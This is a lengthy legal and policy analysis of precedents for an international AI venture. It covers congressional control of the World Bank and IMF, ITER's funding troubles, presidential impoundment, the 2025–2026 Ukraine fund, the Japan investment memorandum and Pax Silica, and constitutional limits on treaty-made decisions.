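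Congress had the finished charters when it passed the act. The act, as printed in *Title 22* of the U.S. Code, authorized the President to accept membership in both institutions on those terms. It also gave the charters' articles on legal status and immunities, including those protecting the Bank's property and staff, "full force and effect" in the United States as soon as membership began.

The United States owed the Fund $2.75 billion and subscribed to $3.175 billion of the Bank's shares. Congress let the Treasury use $1.8 billion of the profits from the 1934 gold revaluation and raise up to $4.125 billion more by selling government bonds. Together these covered the $5.925 billion total, so the Treasury did not have to return to Congress each year for the next installment.

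Only a fifth of the Bank subscription, $635 million, was paid-in capital that the Bank could lend. The remaining $2.54 billion was callable capital, which the Bank could demand only if it needed it to meet its obligations to creditors. Private investors were willing to lend to a bank with that guarantee. The Bank has never had to call this capital.

With the Senate's consent, the President appoints one American governor for both the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, who serves for five years, and an executive director at each, who serves for two. In 1945 Congress also set up a council of senior officials to coordinate these representatives. Under the original Bretton Woods Agreements Act, they needed the council's approval to vote to waive the conditions on the Fund's lending or to declare the dollar a scarce currency. The council had to report to Congress at least every six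 months.

Section 5 reserved the largest decisions to Congress. Without a new law, nobody could act for the United States to:

- change the American quota in the Fund, which determines both its contribution and most of its votes
- change the official value of the dollar
- buy more shares in the Bank or vote to increase its capital
- accept an amendment to either charter
- lend money to either institution

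Congress later relaxed the rule on capital increases, which now applies only if the United States would have to subscribe more capital. Comsat's charter had no clause requiring Congress's approval, so the executive branch could give up the American majority in Intelsat on its own. If an AI venture were chartered on the Bretton Woods model, Congress would have to pass a law before the United States could accept a smaller share of the votes through a change in the founding agreement.

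### Telling American directors how to vote

Congress began instructing the US representatives at the Bank in the 1945 act. It directed the American governor and executive director to obtain an official interpretation of whether the Bank could make stabilization loans, and to propose an amendment if the answer was no.

Since the 1970s, Congress has passed many laws on how the United States should use its "voice and vote" at international lenders. A 1977 law requires American directors to oppose loans to governments that grossly violate human rights, unless the loan serves basic human needs. Under a 1989 law, American directors may not vote for a project with significant environmental effects unless an assessment has been available for 120 days. Another provision requires the American director at the International Monetary Fund to urge the Fund to develop a way to measure developing countries'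 military spending.

These laws decide few loans directly, because the Bank approves ordinary loans by a majority of the votes cast and the United States has less than a sixth of the votes. The laws probably have more effect before a proposal reaches a vote, since the Bank's managers want new capital from Congress and have reason to avoid proposals that the American director must oppose.

A few presidents have raised constitutional objections when signing such laws, and have occasionally said they would treat the instructions as non-binding, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argues that Congress cannot dictate the "time, scope, or objectives" of international negotiations. One federal appeals court took a similar view of a law that required the Secretary of State to negotiate over sea turtle protection.

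Congress has a stronger case for directing US votes at the World Bank than it had for requiring talks with foreign governments about sea turtles, because the United States joined the Bank by statute and with money from Congress. Presidents have also signed many of the laws directing these votes without objecting. A court might still side with the President, but in the meantime Congress can refuse the next capital increase.

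In an AI venture, Congress could instruct the American board member to vote against sending model weights to any country that lacks adequate security. The board member could then not compromise with the other partners on that point, even if the President wanted a compromise.

### How 16 percent becomes a veto

The United States has just under 16 percent of the votes in the World Bank's main lending arm and about 16.5 percent in the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Amending either charter requires the approval of three-fifths of the members with 85 percent of the total votes, and changing IMF quotas also requires 85 percent. The United States is therefore the only member that can block these decisions alone.

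The American veto at the Bank has lasted partly because the other members agreed to protect it. Amendments used to require 80 percent of the vote, so a member needed more than 20 percent to block one. As the American share fell toward that level in the 1980s, the members raised the requirement to 85 percent, effective in 1989. The United States could then let Japan and others take larger shares without losing its veto. By contrast, Intelsat's members wrote rules in 1971 under which the other governors could eventually outvote the United States.

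Section 5 gives Congress much of this veto. In December 2010, the Fund's governors approved a plan to double its quotas and shift votes toward emerging economies such as China and India. The Obama administration had helped negotiate the plan and supported it, but Congress did not pass the necessary law until December 2015, years after most other members had accepted the changes. The plan took effect the following month.

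Partners in a similar AI venture would have to persuade both the President and Congress of any major change. Even if the President agreed, it could take five years for Congress to authorize the American vote.

### ITER and the yearly vote

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its seven members are the European Union (through its atomic energy community, Euratom), China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. They signed the founding agreement in November 2006, and it took effect on October 24, 2007, for an initial 35 years. According to the Department of Energy's *Fusion Energy Sciences FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the United States joined by congressional-executive agreement and the other six by treaty.

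Congress had set the negotiating terms in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025) lists what the act required of any agreement, including:

- a clear definition of the American contribution
- a share of high-technology manufacturing for the United States at least as large as its share of the cost
- no American liability for cost overruns on components made in other member countries
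- full access to all data from the reactor's operation
- an American role in all collective decisions

These terms would suit an AI project well, particularly the guarantee of data. Congress updated the law in 2020, and it now authorizes U.S. participation in building and operating ITER, as the founding agreement provides. Neither law appropriated the money for the whole project.

Euratom pays 45.46 percent of the construction cost and each of the other members pays 9.09 percent, according to the ITER Organization's *2024 Financial Report* (2025). The United States has agreed to pay 13 percent of the operating costs. Members make most of their contribution in kind, by building parts of the reactor and shipping them to France. The United States is responsible for 13 hardware systems, including the central solenoid, a large superconducting magnet. All the solenoid's components had reached the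 site by February 2026, according to US ITER's *Project Update* (2026), but the American work as a whole was just over half complete.

Cash makes up about a fifth of the planned American contribution to ITER, $1.3 billion out of $6.5 billion. Most of the rest goes to American companies and laboratories, which gives members of Congress a reason to support the project. By the end of 2023, it had spent money in 46 states and the District of Columbia.

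Contributions in kind are less convenient for the partners, who cannot redirect a late magnet to other needs as they could cash. The Congressional Research Service names the division of components among several members as one cause of ITER's delays. The ITER Organization reports that the United States had paid €581 million in cash by the end of 2024, more than any member except Euratom. But it had earned the least credit for hardware of the seven members, about 110,000 of ITER's accounting units (roughly €230 million at the 2024 rate), compared with about 133,000 for Russia, the next lowest.

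The 2005 ban on paying for other members' overruns did not keep the American bill down, because it covered only one of the ways a joint project can become more expensive. In January 2008, the Energy Department put the cost at between $1.45 billion and $2.2 billion. The current estimate is $6.5 billion, two to three times as much after inflation. The department attributes the growth to causes including delays, design changes, funding limits and poor management at ITER in its early years.

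### Two months after the agreement took effect

The Energy Department had planned to spend $160 million on ITER in fiscal 2008. In December 2007, two months after the agreement took effect, Congress removed nearly all of it. The cut was part of a large spending bill that lawmakers were trying to keep to a total President Bush would accept, and other physics programs were cut too. Lawmakers at first left about $11 million for research and restored a little more the following summer. The final amount was roughly $26 million, a sixth of the plan.

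Construction in France did not start until 2010, so the other members could absorb the delay. Funding recovered the next year but has never been steady.

| Fiscal year | US funding for ITER (millions of 2023 dollars) | Share of the federal fusion budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 90 | 19% |
| 2008 | 37 | 9% |
| 2009 | 180 | 32% |
| 2014 | 255 | 40% |
| 2017 | 62 | 13% |
| 2020 | 280 | 36% |
| 2024 | 240 | 30% |

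When ITER is well funded, it receives more than a third of the US fusion budget, so it competes with American laboratories for money. In 2016 the Energy Department recommended that the United States stay in ITER for two more years and then reconsider, but warned that the contributions could delay other research facilities (Ambrose 2016, *DOE Recommends US Stay in ITER, Warns of Potential Delays to Other Projects*).

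The Department of Energy is again reassessing how ITER fits into American fusion strategy. It requested $77.5 million for fiscal 2026, and Congress appropriated $170.7 million. It has requested $77.5 million again for fiscal 2027. The House spending bill for 2027 would give the department's Office of Science $8.53 billion, compared with the $7.14 billion requested, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, so Congress may again provide more than the department wants. Even then, the project would need another $3.1 billion after 2027. That is about $260 million a year until the planned finish in late 2039, more than three times the current request.

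The department's accounts show no new money for cash contributions in 2026 or 2027. In June 2026, ITER's council agreed to plan for a shortfall of about €170 million a year, a fifth of annual income, because several members were expected to pay less. Managers deferred work on about twenty systems and planned to cut 6 to 8 percent of staff positions. These details come from Renouveau & Démocratie's *Staff reductions decided at the ITER Organization (IO) in July 2026* (2026), a letter by three unions that represent European Commission staff. ITER's press release about the meeting, *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026), described strong progress and did not mention the shortfall.

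The unions did not name the members concerned, but the United States is very likely one of them, given its budget. It paid €61 million in cash in 2024, so if it stopped paying entirely, that would account for about a third of the gap.

Any ITER member except the European Union can leave after the agreement's first ten years, but it still owes its share of the construction cost. If Congress does not appropriate the US share, the other partners have no way to collect it.

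### Capital in advance or money every year

The United States is a more reliable partner when it pays or pledges capital at the start. By 1946 the World Bank had American money and an American guarantee, which later Congresses did not have to renew. ITER has depended on a new vote in Congress every year, even though its agreement has been in force throughout. Comsat avoided depending on yearly votes by selling shares.

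Congress has become more cautious about capital since 1945. In 2011 it authorized the United States to buy another $13.3 billion of shares in the Asian Development Bank, a regional lender. Only 4 percent was paid-in capital, and the rest was callable. The purchase could take effect only to the extent that appropriations acts provided for it in advance. Congress would probably attach the same condition to a venture that copied the Bretton Woods statute today, so partners would still have to wait for an appropriation but could then rely on the capital.

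The same bank also runs a fund for its poorest members, which donors refill every few years. Congress authorized $461 million for the refills in 2005 and 2011, but only $177 million for the one in 2022. The bank needed less from donors after it reorganized the fund in 2017, which explains at least part of the fall. Each refill gave Congress a chance to reconsider, unlike a single purchase of shares.

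Capital contributions suit a bank better than a laboratory because a bank can lend the money and collect interest. The World Bank does this, and uses callable capital to borrow more. AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, so an AI venture would need new money unless it could sell its services. If it had reliable revenue, members could pay for the first data centers and back its borrowing with callable capital. A purely scientific project without customers would be closer to ITER, which depends on continuing contributions from its members.

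### When the President does not spend the money

Until 2025, partners waiting for American money faced no serious obstacle once Congress had appropriated it. Since then, they have also had to consider whether the President will spend it.

Withholding appropriated money is called impoundment. President Nixon did it on a large scale, and Congress responded with the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. A President who wants to cancel funds must ask Congress to rescind them and can withhold them for up to 45 days of congressional session while Congress considers the request. If Congress does not agree, the administration must release the money. In *Train v. City of New York* (1975), the Supreme Court ruled that the Nixon administration had to make available the full sums a water pollution law prescribed. The ruling was based on the wording of that law, so it left the President's constitutional power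 to impound funds largely unsettled.

President Trump froze foreign development aid on his first day back in office in January 2025, and aid organizations sued. In March the Supreme Court voted five to four to leave in place an order requiring the government to pay about $2 billion for work already done. In July Congress canceled about $9 billion in funding, most of it foreign aid.

At the end of August, Trump asked Congress to cancel another $4.9 billion, including $521 million for American dues to international organizations. Much of the money would expire on September 30, before the 45 days were over, so it would be lost even if Congress did nothing. This tactic is known as a pocket rescission. GAO considers it illegal, but the administration argued that the 1974 act allows a President to make such a request at any time.

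A district judge ordered the administration to commit the funds before they expired. On September 26, 2025, in *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition*, the Supreme Court suspended that order for about $4 billion. The majority thought the government had shown that the 1974 act probably barred the aid organizations' suit, and that the harm to the President's conduct of foreign affairs appeared to outweigh the harm to the organizations. Three justices dissented. The Court stressed that its view was preliminary, but the money expired four days later.

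If that view prevails, private recipients will have little chance of enforcing an appropriation this way. The 1974 act lets the head of GAO sue, but before 2025 that had happened only once, in 1975, and the case ended when the administration released the funds. The Court's concern for foreign affairs would apply at least as strongly to a joint venture with other governments.

The administration has since continued to pressure international bodies. By February 2026 the United States was two years behind on its dues to the International Energy Agency, according to two officials quoted in *US two years behind on payments to energy club it threatened to leave* (Mathiesen and Munster, 2026). The week before, the administration had threatened to quit unless the agency dropped its modeling of net-zero emissions. A President can use unpaid dues to influence an organization's work without any vote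 in its governing body.

Congress can partly protect partners by appropriating money with no expiry date. A President cannot cancel that money simply by waiting for the fiscal year to end, though he can still try to delay spending it. Capital that the Treasury has already paid is safer, because it belongs to the venture. US commitments are usually conditional on the availability of funds. If Congress had appropriated the money and the President refused to spend it, partners could argue that the funds were available and that the United States had broken its promise.

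## Ventures of 2025 and 2026 made without new legislation

In 2025 and 2026 the Trump administration started three large ventures with other governments without a new act of Congress. It set up an investment fund with Ukraine, obtained a promise of $550 billion from Japan, and brought more than 20 governments into Pax Silica, a coalition on AI supply chains. Only the Ukraine fund is based on a binding international agreement.

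| | Ukraine fund | Japan memorandum | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Three managers from each country, unanimously on the largest questions | The US President, after consultation with Japan | Each government for itself |
| Who pays | Both partners | Japan | No government has to |
| What holds the partners to it | An international agreement, Delaware law and arbitration in London | Lost returns and the threat of tariffs | Nothing beyond reputation |
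| How it ends | When both partners decide to close the fund | Written notice from either government | A government can stop taking part |

### An equal partnership with Ukraine

The US-Ukraine Reconstruction Investment Fund is a Delaware limited partnership between the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) and Ukraine's Public-Private Partnerships Agency. DFC is a federal agency that lends to and invests in projects abroad. The two governments signed an agreement on April 30, 2025, to create the fund to invest in mining, energy and infrastructure in Ukraine.

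In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business while the limited partners mostly supply capital. The general partner here is a Delaware company with six managers, three from each country, who work through four committees. According to the legal publisher Chambers and Partners, the two countries have equal votes on the administrative and audit committees, Ukraine has three of the five votes on the committee that searches for projects, and DFC has three of the five on the investment committee. A project therefore seems to need Ukrainian support to be proposed and American support to be funded.

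Some decisions require unanimity:

- changes to the founding documents or the committees' rules
- investments of more than 25 percent of the money available
- material changes to the investment guidelines
- the admission of new limited partners

It is less clear who makes the final decision on smaller investments. Ukraine's Ministry of Economy states in *U.S. and Ukraine Launch Search for an Administrator* (2025) that only the board makes investment decisions, so Ukraine's three managers could block any investment. But Chambers describes a board that delegates its powers to the committees, and DFC could outvote Ukraine on the investment committee. The governments have published only the main terms of the partnership agreement, which do not settle the question.

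Ukraine contributes half of its royalties from new mining, oil and gas permits and from old permits that had gone unused. New mines take years to produce royalties, and the fund began with no cash. In September 2025 DFC committed $75 million and Ukraine agreed to match it, giving the fund $150 million. New American military aid also counts as a capital contribution. If the partners disagree about what the aid is worth, the general partner decides, but its board is split three to three between them. Neither side can take out profits until after 2035.

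The American right to the resources is narrower than the "first choice" described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* on the agreement. A company with a permit has to negotiate with DFC first, but it can offer its output to other buyers at the same time, as long as it does not give them significantly better terms.

### What changed after the March draft

An earlier draft of the partnership agreement gave Ukraine much less. It leaked in March 2025, and the French journal Le Grand Continent published it as *United States-Ukraine Reconstruction Investment Fund Agreement of Limited Partnership* (2025).

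| Subject | March 2025 draft | Final terms |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Three Americans, two Ukrainians | Three from each country |
| Veto | A "golden share" for DFC, whose manager had to approve every resolution | Unanimity on the largest decisions, which protects both sides |
| American aid since 2022 | Counted as capital, to be repaid first | Earned DFC its half of the ordinary units, with no debt |
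| Return on capital repaid first | 4 percent a year, compounded | Contributions repaid, then profits split equally |

The draft left the value of past aid blank. Whatever figure the parties filled in would have compounded at 4 percent a year, growing by almost half in ten years, and Ukraine would have received nothing from its own units until the fund had paid off that amount. If Ukraine's managers missed two meetings in a row, the board could then meet without any Ukrainian present. DFC alone would have chosen any new general partner.

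Ukraine went from a permanent minority to an equal partner within weeks, and American negotiators could concede this without going back to Congress. Congress never considered the agreement, but Ukraine's parliament ratified it on May 8, 2025, and amended the budget code on June 4 to carry it out.

The American obligation is modest, however, because the published terms set no amount that the United States must pay. The draft required neither partner to add to its initial contribution unless it agreed in writing, and it excused DFC from any payment that DFC believed would violate the Antideficiency Act. Ukraine can take a dispute over its votes to arbitrators in London, but they would have no American payment schedule to enforce.

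### The authority for the agreement and for the money

The Ukraine fund needed legal authority both for the international agreement and for DFC's investment. For the agreement, the State Department cited only Article II of the Constitution and the President's power over the "conduct of foreign relations". It cited the same authority for a set of economic agreements with Indo-Pacific countries. For a separate security agreement with Ukraine, it had also cited the commander-in-chief power.

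The reporting law requires officials to explain the basis for relying on Article II. The Congressional Research Service found that the department does not elaborate on how the President's powers support a particular agreement. When the department cites both a statute and Article II, it often leaves unclear whether it considers either sufficient on its own. Some of the statutes it cites do not mention international agreements. For a deal compensating Canada for flood control on the Columbia River, it relied on an existing treaty and a law that only appropriated the money.

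For every non-binding instrument it reported through October 2025, the State Department cited Article II alone as the legal basis, including the President's authority "to determine the form and manner in which the Executive engages in diplomacy". Case law partly supports this. In *Consumers Union v. Kissinger* (1974), a federal appeals court upheld the department's part in arranging voluntary limits by Japanese and European producers on their steel exports to the United States. The reporting law requires officials to put oral international agreements into writing, but it has no clear equivalent for non-binding oral commitments, which may therefore leave no record.

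Congress gave DFC its authority to invest in the BUILD Act of 2018, which created the corporation and lets it buy equity "as a minority investor", including as a limited partner in an investment fund. Congress appropriates money for these investments in general, without voting on each one. The administration could therefore use the 2018 law to form the Ukraine fund in 2025, although Congress did not have such a fund in mind when it passed the law.

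DFC's stake may exceed the act's limits on equity investment. Half of a partnership is not obviously a minority share, and the act as passed in 2018 also limited DFC to 30 percent of the equity in any one project. DFC could answer that the relevant projects are the mines and power plants the fund will invest in, where others may own most of the equity. The act's purpose would be a bigger obstacle for an AI venture. Congress wrote it mainly to draw private capital into developing countries, so it would be a weak basis for a shared AI developer with data centers in the United States.

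### Japan pays and the President chooses

On September 4, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Japan's chief trade negotiator, Ryosei Akazawa, signed a memorandum on Japanese investment in the United States. The *Memorandum of Understanding* sets the total at $550 billion, for sectors including semiconductors, energy, shipbuilding, critical minerals, artificial intelligence, and quantum computing. Investments may continue until January 19, 2029, the last full day of President Trump's term. Investing the full amount by then would require an average of more than $13 billion a month.

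Under the memorandum, the President creates an Investment Committee, chaired by the Secretary of Commerce, to recommend projects. The committee picks its other members, and no seat is reserved for Japan. Before recommending projects, it "should" consult a second committee with members from both countries, which can raise each nation's strategic and legal concerns but has no vote on the choice. The President then selects from the recommended projects. The US Investment Accelerator, an office in the Commerce Department, handles the contracts and manages the investments.

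Once the President has selected a project and Japan has been notified, the memorandum gives Japan at least 45 business days before its payment is due. Japan therefore has nine weeks or more to study the project and obtain the dollars. *New Documents Reveal Next Steps for U.S.-Japan Trade Deal*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, describes this as funding "within 45 days", which presents the minimum as a deadline.

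The United States sets up a separate company or partnership for each project and controls it as general partner, but does not have to invest cash. It intends "where feasible" to arrange federal land, water and power for the projects, and to look for customers. The American committee should prefer Japanese suppliers to comparable ones from other foreign countries, but does not have to prefer them to American ones. Neither government owes the other a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to look after a partner's interests.

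In February 2026 President Trump announced the first three projects, worth a total of about $36 billion. Roughly $33 billion was for gas-fired power generation in Ohio, partly to supply data centers. The other projects were an oil export terminal in Texas and a factory in Georgia for synthetic industrial diamonds. At that stage the projects supported AI mainly by supplying electricity, and Japan was not buying a share in an AI developer or access to a model.

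### How the two countries split the cash

The two governments share each project's free cash equally until each has received a set sum, the deemed allocation amount. After that, 90 percent goes to the United States and 10 percent to Japan. The set sum is the interest on Japan's unrecovered investment plus an installment of the original investment. Japan recovers its investment over the expected life of the project or 20 years, whichever is shorter.

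Suppose Japan puts $10 billion into a project with a 20-year life, at 5 percent interest. The first year's interest and installment are $500 million each, so the set sum is $1 billion. If the project produces $3 billion in cash that year, each government takes $1 billion and they split the third billion 90 to 10, which gives the United States $1.9 billion and Japan $1.1 billion before US taxes. If the project produces only $1 billion, each receives $500 million, and Japan's shortfall carries over to later years.

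The United States takes an equal share from the first dollar, so a project must earn twice what Japan is due to repay Japan on schedule. CSIS points out that these terms are still better for Japan than those the White House described in July 2025, under which the United States would keep 90 percent of the profits.

### What happens if Japan refuses

Japan can decline to fund a project "in its sole discretion" after consulting the United States. If it declines, it gives up its claim to interest but keeps its installments and a tenth of any remaining cash. CSIS overstates this penalty when it describes Japan as forfeiting its distributions.

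In the same example, suppose the project produces $2 billion a year. Japan would normally receive $1 billion in the first year. If it had refused to fund another project, it would instead receive $600 million and the United States $1.4 billion. The reduced terms last until the extra American income equals the sum that Japan declined to provide. If Japan had turned down a $4 billion project, this one investment would take more than ten years to produce that much extra income, though a larger group of projects could do it faster.

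The memorandum also allows the United States to impose tariffs on Japanese goods at whatever rate the President chooses, though the United States "does not intend" to raise the agreed rates as long as Japan funds every project. The wider trade deal had just cut the tariff on Japanese cars from 27.5 to 15 percent. CSIS reports that cars and car parts make up about 21.5 percent of Japan's exports. Waiting for the lower rate had cost Japanese carmakers an estimated $20 million a day.

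This threat depends on US law, since a memorandum cannot give the President power to set tariffs. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the emergency powers act behind many of the President's tariffs does not authorize tariffs. The car tariffs rest on a different law, which covers imports that threaten national security, so the ruling left the President a strong means of pressuring Japan.

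The memorandum nevertheless states that it "does not create legally binding rights and obligations". Several clauses use "shall", which treaty lawyers usually read as a sign of a binding commitment, but the explicit disclaimer is hard to overcome. Either government can end the arrangement at any time by written notice. The two would then "consult amicably" about existing investments, which American managers would still control.

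Japan is best protected before it pays, when it can still examine each project and weigh the penalty for refusing. Once it pays, it has little control over the investment. An ally that funded American AI data centers on these terms would get a claim on revenue but no vote on which models are trained in them.

### Pax Silica's three texts

Pax Silica began in December 2025 as a State Department effort to coordinate friendly governments on the materials, energy, chips and data centers needed for AI. Early accounts differ on who signed. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* lists the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates among the signatories. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the technology policy think tank ITIF, lists seven original signatories: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia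 and Israel. ITIF's list is probably more reliable because it separates the original signatories from governments that joined later.

The December declaration, which NE Global reproduces in full, encourages the signatories to "partner on strategic stacks" of technology and lists frontier foundation (general-purpose) models among the possible subjects. This is the closest any of the three ventures comes to joint development of frontier AI. The governments also promise they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. The text does not define a trusted partner or set a date, and it creates no governing body, budget or voting rule.

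Governments did not all have to accept the same wording. The original text credits President Trump with urging a "new era" of economic diplomacy under American leadership. The Lithuanian government's *Pax Silica Declaration* omits that passage and goes straight from the first paragraph to supply chains. Negotiators can adjust a political declaration for one signatory without reopening it for the others.

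In June 2026, at the coalition's second summit, 35 governments signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. The text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs expresses a "desire to pursue an approach to AI" that favors entrepreneurship and supports innovation-friendly regulation. It does not commit the signatories to build anything together. By August, according to ITIF, 25 governments had signed the original declaration.

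A smaller group went further on November 15, when the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom signed the San Francisco Declaration. The State Department said the declaration gives the coalition "a common baseline and a path to act on it" (quoted in Times of Oman, *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration*, 2026). None of the ten is a member of the European Union.

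The baseline covers sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technologies include software, knowledge, materials and manufacturing capacity whose theft or transfer could give a hostile state a military, intelligence or economic advantage. Model weights seem to belong in this category. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and communications systems. The signatories agreed to cooperate in protecting these assets and called for stronger enforcement of their own national policies, so each government still applies its own law.

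The declaration also proposes five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security. These could become useful for coordinating export controls, for example. But a working group can only recommend policies that its members already have the power to adopt at home.

### What became of the $250 million

In March 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, announced an American contribution to an investment consortium. Bloomberg Government's *US to Put $250 Million Toward Supply Chain Investment Fund* (2026) reported that the United States would administer the consortium, whose members would include SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of Abu Dhabi. Helberg said the members together manage up to $1 trillion in assets, but they had not promised to invest that sum in Pax Silica.

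According to Lokmat Times' *US State Department launches new USD 250 million Pax Silica Fund*, the State Department said only that it "intends, working with Congress," to allocate $250 million in foreign assistance, which fell short of a commitment. In November, *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), from Bureaucracy Times, a website that follows federal agencies, reported that the records it had examined did not establish how much of the sum Congress had appropriated or the department had spent.

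A smaller project, the US State Department's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project*, invited proposals for an AI system to check cargo, starting in Panama. The department announced it on August 12, 2026, and closed applications on August 20. It described a commitment of up to $50 million, but the public listing showed estimated total funding of zero. Bureaucracy Times cautioned that the mismatch needed explaining but did not prove that the money was missing. As of November 17, the publication had not been able to confirm an award.

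In a statement for fiscal 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee calls for a State Department strategy on Pax Silica. The statement is not law, and the strategy would not have to account for individual payments. The fund therefore depends on the appropriations process, which the administration avoided when it chose a declaration over a treaty or a statute.

### Speed, and what a partner can enforce

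The first argument for these arrangements is how quickly they were made. Pax Silica grew from seven signatories to 25 in eight months. Ukraine and the United States signed their agreement and formed the partnership within about a month. The Japanese memorandum came six weeks after the trade deal it was meant to carry out. A treaty can wait much longer than that for a hearing in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

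A general declaration with separate bilateral deals also has the practical advantage of flexibility, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, written for the think tank ORF America. It lets the United States work with each partner on what that partner does best, such as supplying minerals, chip factories or ports. A single treaty would need terms that suited all of them. Bean accepts that critics have called the initiative non-binding, unfocused and centered on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico, but still considers it the best available group for the purpose.

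Bean's own account of the results offers critics considerable support. Apart from the June statement, Bean finds "few tangible outcomes", chiefly a training program with Stanford University and the Panama project. (Bean gives the request for Panama as $50 billion, evidently a slip for $50 million.) Bean wanted to see concrete investments, mineral purchase contracts or a line in an appropriations act by the coalition's first anniversary in December 2026. Each of these would require someone to accept a commitment that the declarations do not contain.

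Pax Silica gives partners nothing enforceable, and the Japanese agreement gives Japan little. The Ukraine fund gives its partners defined votes and access to arbitration. Although the Japanese agreement is non-binding, breaking it can still bring penalties, mainly for Japan. The United States can take a larger share of the cash and raise tariffs if Japan does not pay. If the United States chooses poor projects or manages them badly, Japan can complain in the Consultation Committee and withhold its next payment.

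Speed is most useful when the executive branch already controls what it is offering. Officials can share threat reports or coordinate their use of existing export controls without new legislation, and may need only a declaration. Partners in a frontier AI project would want several years of funding and dependable access to the results. A declaration provides neither, and a later President could ignore it immediately upon taking office.

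The Ukraine fund is a weak precedent for giving allies equal control of an AI company without asking Congress. The fund's mines and power plants will be in Ukraine, and the royalties come from Ukrainian resources, so the United States was gaining a share of control over another country's assets. In the Japanese deal, the projects are on American soil, and the United States kept the right to choose and manage them even though Japan supplies the money.

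## Constitutional limits on foreign votes and on federally chartered companies

Nothing in the Constitution forbids foreign votes in a business as such. Ukraine, for example, appoints half the managers of the Delaware company that runs its investment fund with the United States. Constitutional questions arise when foreign votes decide what other people in the United States may do. An allied AI project could give foreigners a vote on an international board that issues decisions to member governments, which raises the question of whether those decisions bind anyone inside the United States. If the project instead gave them a vote on the board of a company chartered by Congress, the question would be whether foreigners may help direct a body that Congress created.

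### What a treaty can do inside the United States

A treaty can widen Congress's powers. Congress passed a law protecting migratory birds in 1913, but two federal courts held that it had no power to do so. The United States then made a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, and Congress passed a new law in 1918 to carry it out. Missouri sued to block enforcement, but the Supreme Court upheld the law by seven votes to two in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), reasoning that Congress could pass the laws needed to implement a valid treaty. An AI venture would seldom need this added power, because Congress's power over interstate commerce almost certainly covers large data centers already.

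A treaty cannot take away constitutional rights. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court ruled that the military could not try Clarice Covert, a civilian who had killed her husband, an Air Force sergeant, at a base in England. An executive agreement with Britain let US military courts try the families of service members, and a court-martial had convicted her without a jury. Four justices wrote that no agreement with another country can free Congress or the President from the Constitution's limits. Two more agreed only that a civilian facing the death penalty in peacetime was entitled to a jury, but later courts have accepted the broader statement.

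*Bond v. United States* (2014) concerned the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. Carol Anne Bond had spread toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon. All nine justices rejected the conviction. Six held that the law did not cover an ordinary local assault because Congress had not clearly said that it did. The other three would have put constitutional limits on treaties or on the laws that implement them. The Court therefore left *Missouri v. Holland* in place, but if Congress wanted an AI treaty's rules to reach small private developers, it would need to say so expressly.

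Unlike these cases, *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) involved an order from an international body. The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must review the cases of 51 Mexican prisoners whom the police had not told of their right to contact their consulate. One of them was José Medellín, who was on death row in Texas. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with that court's decisions. The Supreme Court majority read this as a promise that the political branches would act, so American courts could not enforce the ruling themselves. Texas executed Medellín that August, which put the United States in breach of its obligation.

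The Supreme Court said that Congress could pass laws to implement such treaties, even for complex commercial disputes, and that its ruling did not disturb the ordinary enforcement of foreign judgments. A foreign partner with a contract claim is therefore in a better position in an American court than one with an order from an international board.

### When treaty partners keep making decisions

An AI board would probably issue decisions for years, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer do. The closest precedent is the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), which concerned that protocol. The protocol banned wealthy countries from producing methyl bromide, a pesticide, after 2004, except for "critical uses" that the parties agreed on.

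In March 2004 the parties allowed the United States 8,942 metric tons for the following year. Up to 7,659 tons could be new supply, with the rest coming from stockpiles. They also agreed that governments should permit new production only if existing stocks were insufficient. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authorized the full 7,659 tons, although the record suggested that American stocks were at least as large as the year's total allowance. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, arguing that the parties' decisions were law because Congress had told EPA to act consistently with the protocol.

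The court disagreed. It reasoned that if the decisions were enforceable like statutes, Congress had either delegated lawmaking to an international body or allowed treaty amendments without the President's signature and the Senate's consent. Either would raise serious constitutional questions, so the court read the protocol and the statute as creating a political commitment instead. It gave the example of a fuel-saving treaty with Germany and France whose members later agreed to cap highway speeds at 45 miles an hour, and thought nobody would believe that such a meeting had changed American law.

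The holding is narrower than that example suggests. The court held that Congress had not made such decisions binding here, but did not rule that Congress lacked the power to do so. Judge Harry Edwards stressed in a separate opinion that the case left open the status of rulings by an international tribunal. The court also noted that the executive branch can still make agreements that constrain its own conduct, as long as they stay within existing statutes and treaties.

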